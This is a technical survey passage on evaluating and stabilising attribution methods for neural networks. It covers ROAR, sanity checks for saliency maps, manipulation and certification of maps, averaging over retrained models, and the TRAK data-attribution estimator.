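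Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore includes retraining:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, from 10% to 90% of them, with the mean colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Average their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger loss of accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. In that test, higher accuracy is better. The next table gives percentage accuracies for two sets of photographs, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (food). The networks scored 66.7% on intact Birdsnap images and 84.5% on intact Food-101 images. The Sobel filter is a standard edge detector that doesn't use the model. The last three rows average over 15 noisy copies of each image.

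| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% deleted | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% deleted | Food-101, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Raw gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Mean of squared gradients | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

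In the deletion test, SmoothGrad does worse than the raw gradient and much worse than a random ranking, while the squared and variance forms do far better than all three. Hooker and colleagues conclude that plain SmoothGrad takes more computation than a single gradient without improving on it.

The reverse test complicates this conclusion because SmoothGrad has the best score in the table there. This is probably because the ranking uses signed values, so the last 10% of pixels are those with the most negative slopes, which can matter as much as the most positive ones. Birdsnap networks reach about 65% accuracy with either the top or bottom 10% of SmoothGrad's ranking, but only about 38% with a random 10%. The deletion test is therefore evidence against using signed SmoothGrad scores to rank pixels by importance. It is weaker evidence about the absolute-value maps that Smilkov and colleagues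 preferred for photographs.

Squaring removes the sign, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single raw gradient, the ranking became only slightly better than random. The large improvement required both squaring and averaging over noisy copies. They did not tabulate a ranking by the absolute value of the finished SmoothGrad score, which would isolate the effect of averaging.

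Using only 15 draws may also have hurt plain SmoothGrad. With that many, the standard error of a pixel's score is about a quarter of the standard deviation of its gradient across noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues report that for many images the mean gradient is small compared with the mean squared gradient. When a pixel's true mean gradient is smaller than the standard error, the sign of its score is largely due to chance, and a pixel to which the model is very sensitive could land at either end of the ranking. In the squared form, positive and negative gradients don't cancel.

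The success of the squared and variance forms doesn't show that they are more faithful either. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two rankings tend to remove whole objects, whereas the others remove scattered pixels. A network can often infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but a pixel in the middle of a large hole has no intact neighbours. A ranking that forms solid patches can therefore reduce accuracy more with the same number of pixels. This would explain why the squared form does much better than the raw gradient in the deletion test but worse when the top pixels are kept.

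Two other papers point to the same problem. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that GradCAM, which gives smooth maps, did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. Smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. A test with this bias can't reliably show whether smoothing makes a map more faithful.

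ROAR also measures something slightly different from faithfulness to the original model, because each new network learns from whatever information remains, including information that the original network ignored. The new network may also learn from the pattern of deleted pixels, since a trained classifier helped to choose them. If the same information appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until every copy is deleted. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem, which is one reason they test several levels of deletion.

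### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Destroying what a model has learned should change any map that explains the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test this in two ways. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compares each new map with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

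Raw gradients changed substantially in both tests. The smoothed gradient also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided Backpropagation, which gave the sharpest maps in Smilkov and colleagues' experiments, barely changed when the weights were scrambled. Its maps looked much like an edge detector's output, which suggests that a clear outline of the object can come from the photograph alone.

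Adebayo and colleagues explain part of this with a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image, applies a ReLU to each result and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are on. In a uniform region the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but near an edge the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it. Edges therefore stand out in the map even when the filter is random.

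Whether smoothing helps in these tests depends on how one compares the maps. Yeh and colleagues randomized only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between the old and new maps. A lower correlation means the map depends more on the weights. Smoothing reduced the gradient's correlation from 0.17 to 0.10 with signed scores, but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 with absolute values. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they don't show that smoothing makes the map depend more on what the model has learned. The correlations are much higher for absolute values, so an absolute-value map can look convincing even when the last layer is random.

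Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is faithful. A map of random numbers computed from the weights would also pass, because it would change whenever the weights did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on the images. In tasks where a picture contains several objects and only one determines the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass a modified version of the test.

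*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to HiT, a vision transformer that scores image patches. Randomizing the weights changed the maps a great deal, which the paper takes to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the trained weights. It also concerns HiT's own maps, so it doesn't indicate what smoothing would do for a transformer's gradients.

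### Shifting every input by a constant

Smoothing also can't repair a fault in the map it averages. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first receives pixel values from 0 to 1. The second receives the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It has the same weights as the first, but its first-layer biases are adjusted to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks give the same output and gradient for every digit, so the researchers argue that their saliency maps should match too.

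Raw gradients and their smoothed versions do match. Maps that multiply the gradient by the input do not, and SmoothGrad inherits this failure. If m is the shift and x + ε is a noisy input to the first network, the second network's averaged map is

E[(x + m + ε) ⊙ ∇f(x + ε)] = E[(x + ε) ⊙ ∇f(x + ε)] + m ⊙ E[∇f(x + ε)]

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The last term is the shift times the SmoothGrad score. Since m is −1 here, the two maps differ at every pixel by the whole of that score, however many draws one takes.

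Integrated Gradients passes or fails depending on its reference image. It passes if the reference is a black image in each network's own coding, because the reference then shifts with the input. It fails if the reference is zero in both, since zero is black for the first network and white for the second. Kindermans and colleagues then used a shift that varies across the image in a checkerboard pattern. Integrated Gradients failed this test even with the black reference, and the checkerboard appeared in the map.

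The two maps arguably measure different things, because each describes the output relative to a different reference image. But a reader who sees only the map can't tell which reference was used, so the reference needs to be reported with the map, smoothed or not.

### Images altered to change the map

A raw gradient map can change completely while the image and the prediction stay almost the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took a photograph and a target map, such as the map of a different photograph, and adjusted the pixels to minimize

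‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here x′ is the altered image, h(x′) its map, hₜ the target map and g the network's output, and γ sets the relative weight of the two goals. They attacked six kinds of map, using 100 ImageNet images for each. The altered images' maps closely matched the target maps, the classifications never changed, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. In one example, the map of an altered dog photograph matched that of a cat.

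Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. All the images that give the network the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient through a large angle while the output stays constant. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along it. For a ReLU network, the curvature is infinite at the kinks where two linear pieces meet.

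When they compute the map, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus function, a curve that rounds off the ReLU's kink by an adjustable amount. For a network with one layer, they prove that this gives the same result as averaging gradients over noise with a nearly Gaussian distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two kinds of map look similar. The softplus version needs only one gradient computation.

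Both kinds of smoothing recovered maps close to the originals from the altered images. Smoothed maps were also much more robust than raw maps when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly. This helps if someone might tamper with an image, for example to hide what a classifier relies on.

The experiment doesn't show that the raw map was wrong, however, because the gradient at the altered image is still the correct slope there. A separate measure, such as infidelity, can test whether the smoothed map accurately predicts the effects of larger changes.

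### What a stability guarantee covers

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves a limit on how much any small change to the image can alter a smoothed map, whereas an experiment can show only that particular attacks failed. The proof requires scores between 0 and 1. When ordinary SmoothGrad's absolute gradients were rescaled to that range, the limit was too weak to be useful. The paper therefore gives a 1 to the pixels with the largest gradients in each noisy copy, for example the top 10%, and a 0 to the rest. A pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it received a 1.

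Suppose one pixel has a share u and another has a smaller share v. Let ρ be the greatest distance by which the image may move, counting all pixel values together, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first pixel is certain to stay at least level with the second if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ v

With u = 0.9 and ρ equal to a tenth of the noise level σ, the left side is 0.86, so no permitted change can make a pixel with a share below 0.86 rank above this one. Applying the same rule to the ranked list of pixels gives a lower bound on how many of the top K pixels stay in the top K.

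This calculation assumes that the shares are known exactly. Estimating them from a finite number of draws means allowing for an error c in each share. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 95% confidence, Levine and colleagues give c as 0.395 for the usual 50 draws and 0.031 for 8,192. In the example above, this lowers the threshold from 0.86 to 0.79 with 8,192 draws and to about 0.03 with 50. The number of draws that produces a stable map may therefore be far too small for a useful guarantee.

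The certificate compares the computed map with the infinitely averaged map of any image within distance ρ. With the chosen probability, the top K pixels of the two maps share at least the stated number. The permitted distance can be very small. The ImageNet certificates that Levine and colleagues plot use ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is enough to change about 58 of the image's 150,528 values by one step on the usual 256-level scale.

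The certificate does not measure faithfulness. The theorem holds for any function that gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, even if the function doesn't use the model. An edge detector averaged over noisy copies of an image could receive a certificate, as could a map that gives every image the same scores.

A map with a weak certificate can still be hard to manipulate. Levine and colleagues found no useful certificate on ImageNet for the mean of squared gradients. But when they attacked smoothed maps of CIFAR-10 images, it was about as robust as a slightly relaxed version of their own method, which was much more robust than SmoothGrad. Protecting a network's predictions also doesn't necessarily protect its maps. They trained a network on handwritten digits to keep its predictions under attack, but an attack on its maps left 58.5% of the top pixels in place, compared with 57.3% for an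 ordinary network.

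## Averaging saliency maps over retrained models

A stability guarantee for a smoothed map covers changes to the image while the trained network stays fixed. Retraining the network with a new seed can also change the map a lot, even if the new network is just as accurate. To average out this variation, researchers train many networks, compute a map from each and take the mean. The mean map describes what networks trained this way tend to use, which may differ from what any one of them uses, including the deployed one.

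### How much maps vary with the seed

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies each of several image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies of each classifier differed only in training seed. The 30 ResNet18 networks for Imagenette reached validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so there was little reason to prefer one over another based on accuracy.

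For each image, the researchers computed the mean µ and standard deviation σ of every pixel's score across the networks, and then the ratio

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖µ‖/‖σ‖

where ‖µ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. At a ratio of 1, a single network's map typically differs from the mean map by as much as the mean map differs from a blank one. Averaging k maps reduces the relative error to 1/(ratio × √k). The table gives the ratios for ResNet18 on Imagenette, and the number of networks that would bring the relative error down to a quarter.

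| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Networks for a relative error of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.589 | 47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 34 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 35 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 108 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 38 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 17 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 12 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 2.363 | 3 |

SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of the other features. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input back through the network, and GradCAM combines a layer's feature maps, weighted by their gradients.

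For the raw gradient, the seed noise is 70% larger than the signal. The true signal-to-noise ratios are somewhat lower than measured, because the mean of 30 maps contains leftover noise that counts as signal. Maps of pure noise would have a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18. Correcting for the leftover noise raises the number of networks needed for SHAP from 108 to nearly 140.

GradCAM's ratios are not fully comparable with the others because it usually sets negative scores to zero, and scores that are never negative can't cancel when averaged. If the scores were Gaussian noise around zero, setting the negative ones to zero would give a ratio of 0.68. The top-layer result is far above this level, but Woerl and colleagues report a ratio below it, 0.61, for an intermediate layer of another network, VGG19, on CIFAR-10.

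A low ratio could also come from fine speckle that wouldn't change how anyone interprets the maps. Woerl and colleagues therefore also looked at the maps themselves, and found networks that emphasized different parts of the same object. For one photograph of a golf ball, the highlighted areas barely overlapped. They chose such examples for their variability, so the examples don't show how often networks differ this much.

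Seed variation also affects attributions for tabular data, where a reader may look only at the top few features. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets. On German Credit, which concerns loan risk, two networks' gradients for the same applicant shared on average 1.35 of their top five features, compared with 1.0 for two different applicants in one network. On Adult, a larger dataset, two networks' gradients shared about four of the top five.

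Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and have unrelated gradients. They start with any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function and shift it up or down by a constant in each region where the first classifier gives one label. The shifted function's sign then matches the first classifier's label everywhere, but its gradient is unchanged except in a thin strip near the decision boundary. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, but the German Credit results show that ordinary training can produce large differences.

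When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same initial weights, the ratio for the raw gradient rose from 0.694 to 0.830. If the mean maps are equally strong, this means only 16% less noise, so batch order and other random choices also contribute to the variation. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied initial weights, batch order and dropout (switching off random units during training) separately, with 100 models for each. Changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap between top features on tabular data, but the three sources differed less on images.

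Attributions can be more consistent across retrained models when they are summarized more coarsely. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of networks that plan delivery routes, compared gradient attributions from four training runs of each variant. It found that two runs agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features at least 95% of the time for one architecture, but as little as 63% of the time for others.

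### Why input noise is not enough

SmoothGrad uses the same trained network for every noisy sample, so averaging more samples does not remove the effect of the network's training seed from the map. In a linear model, for example, the slope is the same at every noisy input. If one seed gives a slope of 2 and another gives a slope of 1, averaging over input noise leaves both slopes unchanged.

Wider noise can reduce the differences between nonlinear networks, as Ye found, by removing local detail on which they disagree. It can't remove disagreement about the broader trend. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, so comparing their results with those for Integrated Gradients alone isolates the effect of the input noise. Adding noise raised the signal-to-noise ratio for all three architectures on CIFAR-10, but for none on Imagenette, where the ratio fell from 0.577 to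 0.470 for ResNet101. The results for the two methods come from different samples of images, so small differences mean little.

The same holds for the random sampling inside an explanation method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five seeds for the model with five seeds for the explainer when predicting student outcomes in four online courses. Feature scores varied much more across model seeds than across explainer seeds, so running the explainer for longer would have reduced only the smaller source of variation.

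### Retraining, scaling and averaging

The procedure for one input is as follows:

1. Train k models on the same data, changing every random choice that would normally change between training runs.
2. Set a minimum accuracy, and choose the class to explain.
3. Compute each model's map for that class with the same settings.
4. Put the maps on a common scale if the models' output scales are arbitrary.
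5. Average the maps, and report the standard deviation and standard error of each score.

Retraining with a new seed doesn't always produce a different model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which treats the explanations from repeated training as samples from a population, notes that boosted trees are deterministic unless training subsamples the rows or columns. Without subsampling, twenty retrained models would be identical, and the standard deviation of zero across their explanations would give a false impression of stability.

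The second step affects what the average describes. Black and colleagues explain the class that most of the models predict, and include every model in the average. Apicella and colleagues compare only models that are close to the best accuracy and predict the same class for the input. An average that leaves out models predicting a different class describes only the models that make this prediction, not all the models the training procedure produces.

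Scaling also affects the target. Suppose two models give two features the scores (10, 0) and (0, 1). Their plain average is (5, 0.5), which mostly reflects the first model. Dividing each map by its length before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), so both models count equally. This makes sense if the first model merely has larger outputs, but it discards information if that model is really more sensitive to the input. Dividing all the maps by one shared number keeps their relative sizes.

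Training more models reduces the standard error but not the standard deviation, which measures how much the maps differ between models. Averaging reduces the artefacts of training by a factor of 5.5 with 30 networks and about 7 with 50, although Woerl and colleagues say it removes them. They acknowledge that the effects of the architecture and training settings remain.

Averaged maps also agree with each other more than individual maps do. Black and colleagues found that averaging roughly doubled agreement on their main measures. This follows largely from the arithmetic. If two models' maps have correlation r and their deviations from the mean map are independent, two averages of k models each have correlation

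kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]

On German Credit, r was 0.28, so two averages, each over 15 models, should have a correlation of about 0.85. The averages can therefore look nearly the same even though the individual models disagree.

### Explaining the ensemble itself

An alternative is to combine the k models into one and explain that. Let the combined score be F(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ fⱼ(x). Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives,

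∂F/∂xᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

For plain gradients, the mean of the maps is therefore exactly the map of the averaged model. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove the same for Integrated Gradients and for one form of layer-wise relevance propagation in ReLU networks. So one can compute the averaged model's map by loading one model at a time, which saves memory.

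The mean of the maps differs from the averaged model's map when a nonlinear step comes before the average. If two models have slopes of 3 and −1, the averaged model has a slope of 1, but the mean of the absolute slopes is 2. Dividing each map by its own length can also make the two differ. In the earlier example, the averaged model has slopes of 5 and 0.5, but the mean of the scaled maps gives both features 0.5.

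The saliency map also depends on which output the ensemble averages. Many ensembles average probabilities rather than the raw scores that produce them. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the raw scores. A model with p = 0.5 therefore gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.99. The resulting map is correct for the ensemble's probability, but it mostly reflects the models with p near 0.5. If the ensemble takes a majority vote instead, its output is constant except where the vote changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

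### A precise zero for a feature every model uses

Suppose a researcher trains 100 models, and a feature's attribution is +0.8 in half of them and −0.8 in the other half. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the standard error is 0.8/√100 = 0.08, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.16. The estimate of the mean is precise, but the feature is important in every one of the 100 models even though its mean attribution is zero.

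This can happen when two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal throughout the training data. Let z be a prediction based on the other features. Half the models could compute z + 0.8(x₁ − x₂) and the rest z − 0.8(x₁ − x₂). All of them predict z on the training data. Their average is z on every input, so a score of zero for x₁ is correct for the averaged model. But if a new input has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the two groups' outputs differ by 1.6, and the mean map does not show this.

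A researcher using classifiers to study which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, for example, may want to discount effects that reverse from one seed to the next. But a loan applicant refused by a deployed model needs to know what that particular model did. If a feature's attribution for that model is −0.8, it would be wrong to report the average of zero from the other runs instead.

Averaging can also mislead when no score is negative. If two features carry the same information, half the models may use only the first and half only the second, with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), although no model uses both. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, no single ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and place one feature above the other.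 They propose averaging over models and reporting a tie.

A tie between two features has to be stated explicitly, because their computed averages will almost never be exactly equal. Let Δ be the gap between the two features' mean scores and s the standard deviation of their difference across models. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging at least 2.71s²/Δ² models, which limits the chance of putting the features in the wrong order to about 5% if the errors are normally distributed. A gap of s/5 requires 68 models. If the gap is zero, either feature is equally likely to have the higher average, however many models are used.

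### Signs, quantiles and clusters

Several summaries of the individual scores can show information that is lost in the mean. The table compares the feature from the example with one whose scores are Gaussian around zero and one that no model uses.

| Feature, over 100 models | Mean | Standard error | Mean absolute score | Lower and upper quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half +0.8, half −0.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 | −0.8, 0.8 |
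| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.64 | −0.54, 0.54 |
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Black and colleagues use a binomial test to decide whether a majority of models for one class could be due to chance, and their ensemble gives no prediction if it could. The same test is a simple way to check whether models agree on the sign of a saliency score. At the 5% level, at least nine of ten models must agree, or 15 of 20. Five models are too few because all five would agree by chance 6.25% of the time, which is why their five-model ensembles never made a prediction. With ten models and an image of 150,528 pixel values, about 3,200 values would pass the test even if every sign were a coin toss.

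Bykov and colleagues replace the mean at each pixel with a percentile of the models' scores. If the 5th percentile is positive, about 95% of the models give that pixel a positive score. The 95th percentile is high wherever even a small share of models gives a high score. In one test, the 5th-percentile map for "horse" highlighted a watermark that often accompanied horses in the training photographs. This is strong evidence that the reliance on the watermark didn't depend on one draw of the weights.

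Their experiment with 100 separately trained networks suggests that cancellation also occurs in practice. The networks classified handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, and the researchers measured how often a digit pixel scored higher than a background pixel. It did so 88% of the time in the 95th-percentile map, 16% in the 5th-percentile map and 50% in the mean map, which is no better than chance. Digit pixels thus tended to have higher high scores and lower low scores than background pixels, so averaging hid the fact that the networks disagreed most about the pixels that mattered.

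A percentile map can take its values at different pixels from different models, so it isn't any one model's map. Clustering instead groups similar whole maps and averages within each group. In the example above, it would recover one group at +0.8 and another at −0.8. The maps must keep their signs, because their absolute values are all 0.8 and would form a single group.

Bykov and colleagues sorted absolute-gradient maps for a picture of trousers into seven clusters, which they interpret as different prediction strategies. The maps came from one network with random units switched off, so they don't show that retraining would produce seven strategies. A clustering algorithm can also divide a continuous spread of maps into groups. Repeating the analysis on a new set of models would show whether the same groups reappear.

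### Noise on the weights instead of retraining

Retraining dozens of networks often takes too much compute. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) instead multiply each weight of one trained network by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. They average the maps from the altered networks and report that ten networks are enough. They choose σ so that the network loses about 5% of its accuracy advantage over guessing. For example, a ten-class network with 90% accuracy would fall to about 86%, since guessing gives 10%.

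On 256 images of digits with photographic backgrounds, NoiseGrad scored 0.364 for faithfulness, compared with 0.347 for SmoothGrad and 0.341 for the raw gradient. It improved stability much more, reducing the maps' sensitivity to small input changes from 0.059 to 0.022. FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the input and the weights, improved both scores slightly further.

These results support NoiseGrad as a way of smoothing one network's map. They don't show that it reproduces the variation between seeds, because the comparison included no retrained networks. All the altered networks lie around one set of trained weights, whereas retraining can reach quite different weights. As σ shrinks to zero, the averaged map approaches the original network's own map.

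*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* gives some evidence that substitutes that need less computation can give different results from retraining. It compared the 100 trained networks with variants of a single network, sampled either by dropout or from a Gaussian approximation around the trained weights. In the 5th-percentile maps, 99.99% of the positive score fell on the digit for the trained networks, compared with 98.8% for dropout and 78% for the Gaussian approximation.

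A few extra training runs can test whether weight noise is an adequate substitute for retraining. One can train five networks from different seeds, average the saliency maps over noisy copies of each, and compare the five averages. If they differ by more than their standard errors can explain, weight noise has missed some of the variation between seeds, and taking more noise samples around one network will not recover it.

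## Averaging data attributions over retrained models: TRAK

Retraining a network with a new seed changes the attribution scores of its training examples as well as its saliency maps. TRAK reduces this variation by combining several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data. It averages two parts of the score separately and then multiplies the averages, so it estimates a different quantity from the mean of the single-network scores.

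### Predicting the output of a model trained on less data

A data attribution method takes a training set of n examples and a model output, such as the score for the correct class of one test photograph, and returns a score for each example. Park and colleagues judge these scores by how well they predict the output of a new model trained on part of the data. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. Most attribution methods assume, explicitly or implicitly, that influences add up this way.

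Suppose training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 for a photograph. The table compares the summed scores of four subsets with invented outputs for models trained on those subsets.

| Subset | Summed scores | Predicted rank | Retrained output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.4 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| A, C | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

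The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks. With m subsets and a difference dⱼ between the two ranks of subset j, it is

LDS = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ²/[m(m² − 1)] = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

A method's LDS is the average over many test examples. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the LDS unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every score, because all the subsets have the same size. A high LDS therefore supports the predicted order of the subsets, but it does not show that removing A would lower the output by 0.5.

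Park and colleagues use 2,000 test examples and 100 random halves of the training set. They train five models on each half and average the five outputs to reduce seed noise.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example that summed scores can't capture. Training examples fall into four groups, and the output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4; otherwise it is 0. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} give 1, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} give 0. No set of four scores can rank both of the first two pairs above both of the last two, because the scores of the first two pairs add up to the same total as those of the last two. A method can therefore have a low LDS because influences aren't additive, even if its estimate for each example is good.

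### Datamodels, the costly reference

The most direct way to get a high LDS is to fit the scores to the outputs of retrained models. Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels do this by linear regression. They train a model on each of m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ and record its output f(z; Sⱼ) on the test example z. They then choose the n scores β that minimize

(1/m) Σⱼ [β · 1(Sⱼ) − f(z; Sⱼ)]² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|

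where 1(Sⱼ) is a list of n entries, with a 1 for each training example in the subset and a 0 for each of the others. The last term pushes most of the scores to zero.

The regression can reuse the same trained models for every test example, but it needs a great many of them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the regression must estimate 50,000 scores for each test image from noisy outputs. Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 models for this dataset. They treat datamodels as an oracle, a method that predicts well but usually takes too much computation to run.

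### From a network to a logistic regression

TRAK avoids most of the retraining by estimating how the model's output would change if one training example were missing. This change is easy to approximate for a logistic regression, so TRAK first approximates the network as one.

The first step is to linearize the network. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class of an example z. TRAK explains the log-odds, f = log[p/(1 − p)]. The usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a logistic regression with output f. In a real network, f depends on the weights θ in a complicated way, so TRAK replaces it with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights θ*:

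f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

This gradient is with respect to the weights rather than the pixels. The approximate output is linear in θ, so the entries of the gradient act as the input features of a logistic regression.

A network with millions of weights would give this regression millions of features. The second step therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P with k columns, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers:

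φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*)

Random projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, up to a common scale factor. In the linearized model, these inner products determine how a training step on one example changes the output on another. Park and colleagues' experiments use projection dimensions k from 1,000 to 20,000.

The third step estimates the effect of removing training example i. It starts from the fitted regression, leaves out the example and takes one step of Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move towards the new minimum. After some simplification, the estimated effect on the test example z is

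τᵢ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where φᵢ is the projected gradient of training example i, and the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of all n training examples. The first factor is the kernel score. It is large when the two gradients are similar in a way that few other training gradients share. With k = 1, for example, it reduces to φ(z)φᵢ/Σⱼφⱼ². If every gradient equals 1, each of ten training examples has a kernel score of 0.1, and each of a hundred has 0.01.

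The second factor is a weight equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong classes on training example i. The weight is near zero for an example that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, because such an example has little effect on the fitted parameters.

The exact Newton formula also contains a diagonal matrix R inside the inverse, with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and a denominator that depends on how strongly each example determines its own fitted output. Park and colleagues left both out after testing them on CIFAR-2, the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, with k = 2,000. The simplified formula had an LDS of 0.499. Restoring the denominator made no difference, but restoring R as well reduced the LDS to 0.430. They therefore omitted R because of the experiment, although the derivation alone would favour keeping it.

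The other parts of the formula matter more. Without the weights the LDS was 0.391, and without the inverse matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ it was 0.056.

### Why each model sees a different part of the data

The fourth step repeats these calculations for M trained models and averages the results. TRAK trains each model on a random subset, usually half of the data, to deal with duplicated and redundant examples. Training on the full dataset with new seeds would be enough to reduce seed noise.

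Suppose that two training photographs are identical, and that a model's output on a test image is 1 if it trained on at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Removing only one from the full dataset has no effect because the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero, however many seeds one averages over. But removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

In a random half of the data, the second photograph is missing about half the time, and adding the first then changes the output by 1. The average effect of each photograph over random subsets is therefore 0.5, and the two scores add up to the correct total. In general, the aim is to approximate

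E[f(z; S′ ∪ {i}) − f(z; S′)]

where the average runs over random subsets S′. This is approximately the mean output of models trained with example i minus that of models trained without it, which is closely related to what datamodels estimate.

In principle, a model trained on a subset should contribute only to the scores of the examples in that subset, because the Newton formula concerns the removal of an example that the model has used. The implementation instead uses every model to score all the training examples, which Park and colleagues found gave marginally better results. Their ablations also don't compare models trained on random subsets with models trained on the full data with new seeds, so the case for subsets rests mainly on the theoretical argument.

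On CIFAR-2, scores from models trained on half of the data were also predictive for models trained on 75% of it, though somewhat less so than for other models trained on half.

### Two averages and a product

Let Kₘ be the kernel score that model m gives to a training example, and let qₘ be the corresponding weight. TRAK's ensemble score is

τ = [(1/M) Σₘ Kₘ] × [(1/M) Σₘ qₘ]

For example, two models might give kernel scores of 0.2 and 0.6 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying each model's score by its weight gives TRAK scores of 0.18 and 0.06, with a mean of 0.12. Averaging the kernel scores and the weights before multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

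The gap between the two results is the covariance of the factors:

mean of products − product of means = Cov(K, q) = −0.08

Here the model with the higher kernel score has the lower weight, so the covariance is negative. Adding more models would not remove this gap unless the two factors were uncorrelated across models. Averaging the factors separately changes the quantity being estimated and may also affect the variance.

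Park and colleagues chose separate averaging mainly for numerical stability. On CIFAR-2 with k = 2,000, it gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging the finished scores. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from lower variance and how much from the different target.

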